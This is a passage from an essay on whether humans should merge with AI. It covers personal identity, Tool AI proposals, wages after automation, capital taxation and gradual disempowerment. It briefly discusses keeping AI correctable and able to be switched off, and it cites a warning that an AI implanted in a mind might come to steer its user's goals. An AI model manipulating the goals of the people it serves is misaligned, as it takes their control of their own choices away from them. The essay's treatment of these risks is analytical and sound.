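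Even if the chips support consciousness, the person who gets them may not survive, because a person can't lose an essential property and go on existing. If a working brain is essential, replacing too much of it is fatal, an outcome Schneider calls "brain drain". If psychological continuity is essential, a drastic change to memory or personality could break it. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes adding a memory chip, then years later a link to the internet, then one enhancement after another, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

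The death might go unnoticed, because the new person would have the customer's memories and would sincerely tell the family that the procedure had worked. Schneider therefore warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives "unbeknownst to them", a warning that Fortune printed in November 2026 alongside Kurzweil's enthusiasm for merging. For the same reason, she and Turner doubt that any experiment could show which account of identity is true. They recommend "metaphysical humility". Regulators should make sellers disclose the dispute about identity along with the medical risks, and devices should work alongside healthy brain tissue instead of replacing it.

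Schneider is more hopeful about testing for consciousness. Doctors could put chips into the relevant parts of patients' brains and ask whether any experience had disappeared. This would reveal a chip that changed patients' answers. But a chip that perfectly imitated the tissue it replaced would produce the same answers whether or not the patient still felt anything, so passing the test would not fully prove that the chip preserved consciousness.

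Her argument about identity has a gap too. She told TNW (2019) that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", and that any cut-off, whether 15% of the brain or 75%, seems arbitrary. Chalmers relies on the same lack of a cut-off to argue that Dave survives to the end. Neither conclusion follows from the lack of a cut-off. Some people are bald even though no single hair separates a full head of hair from baldness. A person might likewise gradually cease to exist over many upgrades, even if no single upgrade was fatal.

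### Is ordinary change a fair comparison?

People who favour enhancement can point out that a woman of eighty may share few opinions, habits or memories with the girl she was at five, yet nobody thinks the girl died. This is a good reply to the claim that a lot of change must kill a person. But the woman has had the same living body and brain throughout, so nearly every account agrees that she survived. Her case can't tell us whether she survived because of her brain or her chain of memories, and Merge would preserve only the chain of memories.

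The changes would also have to be much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person loses 2% of their remaining original memories, values and habits each year. After sixty years they still have about 30%. If they instead get a monthly upgrade that preserves 95% of what was left, they have about 30% after two years and 0.2% after ten. Each upgrade seems mild, and each version of the person keeps most of the one before, but hardly anything connects the last version directly to the first.

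The best argument for seeing merging as growth is that upgrades might add abilities without removing anything. A merged person could keep every memory and still love the same people. But a mind that understood a thousand times more would probably revise many of its beliefs and goals, as children do when they grow up. Engineers could try to keep its values from changing, though it might then be unable to correct its mistakes.

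Replacing neurons doesn't by itself make anyone more intelligent. Chalmers's argument works because each device does exactly what the old neuron did, so Dave is no cleverer after 100 months than he was before. To match a superintelligence, he must also change how he thinks. Chalmers believes Dave could survive this too if engineers altered one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

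Dave could also run his existing mind on faster hardware. This would leave his memories and character unchanged, and it may be the most promising way to gain some of the advantage of merging while remaining the same person. But in 1993 Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. A very fast human might likewise never reach the insights of a superintelligence.

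Gradual change also takes time. In the earlier example of accelerating AI, software became a million times better in 59 months, and by then Dave would still have 41% of his brain left to replace.

### What escape from the dilemma costs

Anyone who merges with machines to keep up with them may need a change so large that they would not remain the same person. They would almost certainly remain the same person after a small change, but it may leave them far behind the machines.

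If an unbroken chain of psychological continuity is enough for survival, however long the chain gets, you could become a superintelligence by small steps and still be you. But "survival" would then mean very little, since a being with 0.2% of your original traits would count as you, and you might care about it no more than about a distant descendant. If the account also requires that only one such being exists, you could never safely run a second copy of yourself. AI systems would not face this limit, and easy copying is one of their biggest advantages.

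On Parfit's view, it doesn't matter whether the merged being is you. But his reasons for caring about a future person weaken as the psychological connections to that person do, so they favour modest enhancements over radical ones. People who think there is no self don't have to answer the question either. They might still welcome a superintelligent successor, but they can't say that merging saves anyone.

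Weir thinks this undermines the usual case for radical enhancement. People want to merge so that they can enjoy the result themselves, which makes sense only if identity is something deep. But they expect uploading to work because they think identity is only a matter of continuity. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defends this way of thinking by arguing that someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces should start to value such solids. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst in the belief that it magically prevents drunkenness should value it less on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

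The amethyst comparison fits people whose wish to survive depends on believing in something like a soul. Many people have no such belief and still want to survive. If Weir is right, ordinary survival loses value too, so his argument doesn't count against merging in particular. He also draws a narrower, sounder conclusion, that people who care about continuity have good reason to prefer enhancements that keep it strong.

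On the brain view, you could attach any amount of hardware to your brain and survive, as long as the brain stayed intact. Turner and Schneider recommend adding hardware this way, though they caution that even additions could go too far. But hardware that depended on your brain for each step would be too slow to compete with machines that ran independently. If the hardware ran without your brain's input, you would survive, but in much the same position as someone who owns a powerful AI and has no implant.

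## Keeping a place for humans who do not merge

People might do perfectly well owning a powerful AI without having an implant. They could also stop short of superintelligence, build a superintelligence that serves them, live on income that doesn't come from work, or reserve important decisions for humans. The argument for merging depends on the assumption that nothing else would protect people's income, power and safety as well.

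### Tools instead of superintelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to superintelligence. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would bar developers from building any AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Systems with one or two of these properties would remain legal as "Tool AI", with more safeguards for those with two. Biologists would still get excellent tools, though he accepts that cures would take longer.

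*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in *Keep The Future Human*, explains what this would require. Humans would make the key decisions. For anything a system did on its own, its developer would have to state and justify the probability that it would exceed its limits. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but someone still has to express that guarantee in mathematics. Governments would also have to restrict the release of powerful open models and agree on the limits with one another, and compliance would be hard to verify.

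In March 2025, Aguirre thought such tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Today's models are far more capable, so a limit at the level he had in mind would now mean giving up systems that people already use.

Tool AI would leave people with less to keep up with, so they would have less reason to merge. Even with Tool AI, Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years, and thinks some form of basic income or basic assets will probably be necessary.

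### Superintelligence that serves people

People wouldn't need to match a superintelligence that cared about everyone. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls an aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing lives. Engineers would have to give the superintelligence the right goals before it became too powerful to correct, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

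"Aligned" can also mean just that an AI does what its developer wants. Such an AI would protect everyone else only as long as its developer wanted it to. To protect the public, it would need to answer to the public, or have goals that its owners couldn't change on their own.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Some economists think people could keep earning good wages even if AI were better at every job, because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work for which they give up the least. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. With an hour of scarce computing power, an AI can do $2,000 worth of engineering or $1,000 worth of doctoring, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of doctoring in an hour.

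Together, the AI and the human produce $2,200 an hour if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients, but only $1,200 if both see patients. The human keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it, because the AI produces more value doing engineering.

Now suppose that anyone can rent another copy of the AI for $10 an hour. A hospital no longer has to take an AI away from engineering to treat patients. Five hours of the human's work are worth one of the AI's, so the hospital won't pay her more than $2 an hour. If a copy costs $1, the hospital won't pay her more than 20 cents. Hiring her for $1.90 when copies cost $10 still saves the hospital ten cents an hour, so there are gains from trade, but she can't live on that wage.

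Smith replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so using it to practice medicine would always mean giving something up. That keeps human wages high only if the supply of AI can't catch up with demand. If companies can add copies for $10 an hour, they will keep adding them until the next use is worth no more than $10 an hour.

Smith largely accepts this. He says good wages are possible but not guaranteed, and that they depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land would be dangerous, because people need those too and the owners of AI might outbid them. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but because of cars, the land and labour spent on horses became more valuable elsewhere. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that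 people need.

### Wages after full automation

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guessed that there was a one-in-three chance of this happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He wrote the essay for Epoch AI, shortly before he co-founded Mechanize. In his model, output depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*, such as factories and roads:

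output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*. When *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the wage falls to 100^(−0.4), or 16% of its old level, if AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its old level. But if output also depends on a fixed supply of land, so that *b* is only 0.3, the wage ends up 37% below its old level, and technology would have to improve by nearly 60% to restore it.

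Barnett expects rapid innovation to hold wages up for some years, perhaps long after AGI arrives. In the long run, he thinks innovation must slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. With machines that need less energy than a person, wages could stay below that level.

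Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, a worker's pay can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, but average wages still end up higher than before AGI, though they then stop rising with the economy. Labour gets at most 1% of national income if computers can do 99 times as much as all human workers together, and about a millionth if they can do a million times as much, even though wages haven't fallen.

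Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly because Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land. He treats energy and computing power as a single resource that can grow without limit. He also expects people to keep some jobs that aren't worth automating, perhaps in hospitality, crafts or academic economics. But those jobs must pay less than the computing power needed to replace the worker would cost, because otherwise employers would automate them.

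Forecasts about partial automation are more optimistic. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average American wages for now, even as workers' share of national income fell. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, as it would under full automation. But average wages don't account for people who lose their jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) finds that pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks because fewer people are employed.

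### Income from ownership and taxes

People who own part of the machines don't need wages, but most people own very little. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which doesn't help make robots or chips. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

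Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The highest figure on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, and higher still if the rich save more and earn better returns. They see a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

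In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood propose changing taxes in stages. Once wages are a small part of income, governments would mainly tax what people consume. If AI systems later absorbed most resources for purposes other than human consumption, governments would tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best rate for this tax is about 4% a year, equal to the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. Governments could also buy shares in AI companies now through public funds, or give every citizen some. This would protect people against an uncertain future, because they would already own the shares if their wages collapsed.

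ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects that moving taxes from labour to capital could slow investment and research while China spends heavily. Korinek and Lockwood also advise against taxing ordinary returns on capital in today's economy, so much of this disagreement is about timing. Companies might also move their profits abroad, so Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the international minimum tax on the most profitable companies, which would require governments to cooperate.

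All these plans assume that someone will enforce them. Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that property rights will last indefinitely and that people will keep investing sensibly when machines can outthink them.

### Decisions reserved for humans

The law could require a human to be the judge, the minister or the officer who orders an attack. The requirement would be meaningless unless they had time to understand what they were approving. A judge who receives 40 machine-drafted rulings in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but only 72 seconds if there are 400.

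Such a law would therefore also have to limit how many decisions each official makes, or give officials trustworthy AI systems to help them check those decisions. People can accept some delay in court or in parliament, but delay is much harder to accept in missile defence, where a rival that leaves the decision to machines can act first. Reserved offices could keep people in charge of important choices but would provide an income for very few.

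### Can people who aren't needed defend their rights?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any machine rebelling. As Jedlička summarises their scenario, AI takes over work and economic decisions, fills culture with machine-made content and runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real part. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told the interviewer Wilbin in August 2025 that this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

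Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Borretti argues that people living on a basic income could lose this power if their government got its revenue from machines. The government would have little reason to educate them and might eventually question why it pays them. They would have no leverage from going on strike, and they couldn't easily revolt if an AI watched every citizen. He concludes that laws and institutions can't solve the problem, so people must not build superintelligence.

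Workers would also lose their power as savers. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income can pay for further automation. Until then, automation that impoverishes workers can undermine its own funding by reducing their savings, but afterwards it can continue without their money.

Ownership may not be enough either. Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy, which once owned almost everything and still lost its dominance. But many aristocrats stayed rich and safe for generations afterwards, a better outcome than Borretti expects for the rest of us.

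Borretti goes too far in saying that the problem has no solution. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the best-protected groups in many democracies, though they have votes, and children who expect to grow old themselves. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and still serves its citizens, probably because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that people should secure their rights and their shares before they lose their bargaining power. But every oil state relies on human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that replaced them would have to be built to refuse illegal orders, and the government would have to be unable to change that.

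Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. In Jedlička's view, people who saw that they were losing power would organise, and some would fight. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, however, questions whether a society could recognise the problem and coordinate a response once its shared understanding had deteriorated.

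The futurist John Smart, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, hopes that personal AIs will help citizens resist. He cites research finding that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population, and suggests that people's AIs could organise boycotts and flood regulators with legal arguments while their owners slept. But those movements faced governments that needed their people, and a boycott by people with no money to spend would put much less pressure on a company.

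### Would merging solve this problem?

If the human part of merged people added little to the work, they would depend on property and law, just as unmerged people would.

People who merged would also depend on whoever owned and maintained the machines. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, and users could no longer count on repairs. Someone whose memory or judgement ran on a company's servers would have far more to lose. Owning shares in AI companies might protect a person better than having an implant.

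Merging could still help if it let some people understand the machines better, since they might notice abuses sooner and warn everyone else. But they would need reliable control over their own hardware. divergentfractal warns in *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* that an AI inside the mind might begin by serving someone's goals and end by helping to choose them. Whoever controlled the AI could then also control the person.

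### When everyone has to upgrade

Once all ten job candidates in the earlier example had implants, each had the same chance of being hired as before. Repeated upgrades could leave people steadily worse off. Suppose 100 equally able lawyers share $10 million a year in fees, in proportion to their ability. An implant doubles a lawyer's ability and costs $40,000 a year.

| Lawyers with implants | A lawyer with an implant keeps | A lawyer without one keeps |
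|---|---|---|
| None | | $100,000 |
| One | $158,020 | $99,010 |
| 99 | $60,503 | $50,251 |
| All 100 | $60,000 | |

Each lawyer does better by getting the implant, whatever the others do. Yet once they all have it, each is $40,000 worse off than when nobody had it. If a new model doubles their ability again for another $40,000, they will all buy that too, and each will keep only $20,000. They might well vote to ban the implants, even though any lawyer who refused one alone would be worse off.

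Some benefits don't depend on having an advantage over other people. Clients would gain if the implants also led to fairer verdicts, and a better memory is pleasant to have even if everybody has one.

People can also feel this pressure because others tell them they have no choice. The entrepreneur David Vivancos, in the same collection of essays as Smart, calls resistance to AI "an illusion of choice" and says those who hesitate will lose their chance to shape it. He is writing about AI in general, not implants, but the more people believe such a claim about implants, the harder it becomes to refuse one.

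### Who could merge, and who could refuse

If Torres is right that the rich would keep digital life for themselves, merging can't protect most people, so they will need other safeguards. Torres also expects uploaded people to share memories so freely that they blend into a single hive mind. This is speculative, but if it happened, merging would be a poor way to preserve anyone's individual place in the world.

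*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that extreme technology could create pressure for people to merge with one another, combining many humans into fewer beings. Its example of coercion comes from Grace Walker's novel *The Merge* (2025), in which a British government effectively forces couples to share one body. A novel isn't evidence that any government plans this, but a state short of food or energy could have a motive.

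People who defend enhancement also have a reasonable case. divergentfractal argues that we have no moral duty to keep every weakness evolution left us, and that people already accept glasses, insulin and artificial joints. A ban on implants could also hurt patients, since a device that restores sight might later provide night vision. But divergentfractal also predicts that healthy people will enhance themselves because the people they compete with and answer to have done so. A choice made under that pressure is less free than a decision to treat an illness.

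Protecting both people who refuse to merge and people who accept would take more than a right to refuse. A 2008 American law forbids employers from using genetic information in hiring decisions, and a similar law could stop them from demanding implants or asking about them. But it couldn't easily stop them from preferring faster workers, so people who refused would also need an income they could live on without having to outcompete those workers. Those who accepted would need the right to have their implants removed, and a guarantee of repairs if the maker went out of business.
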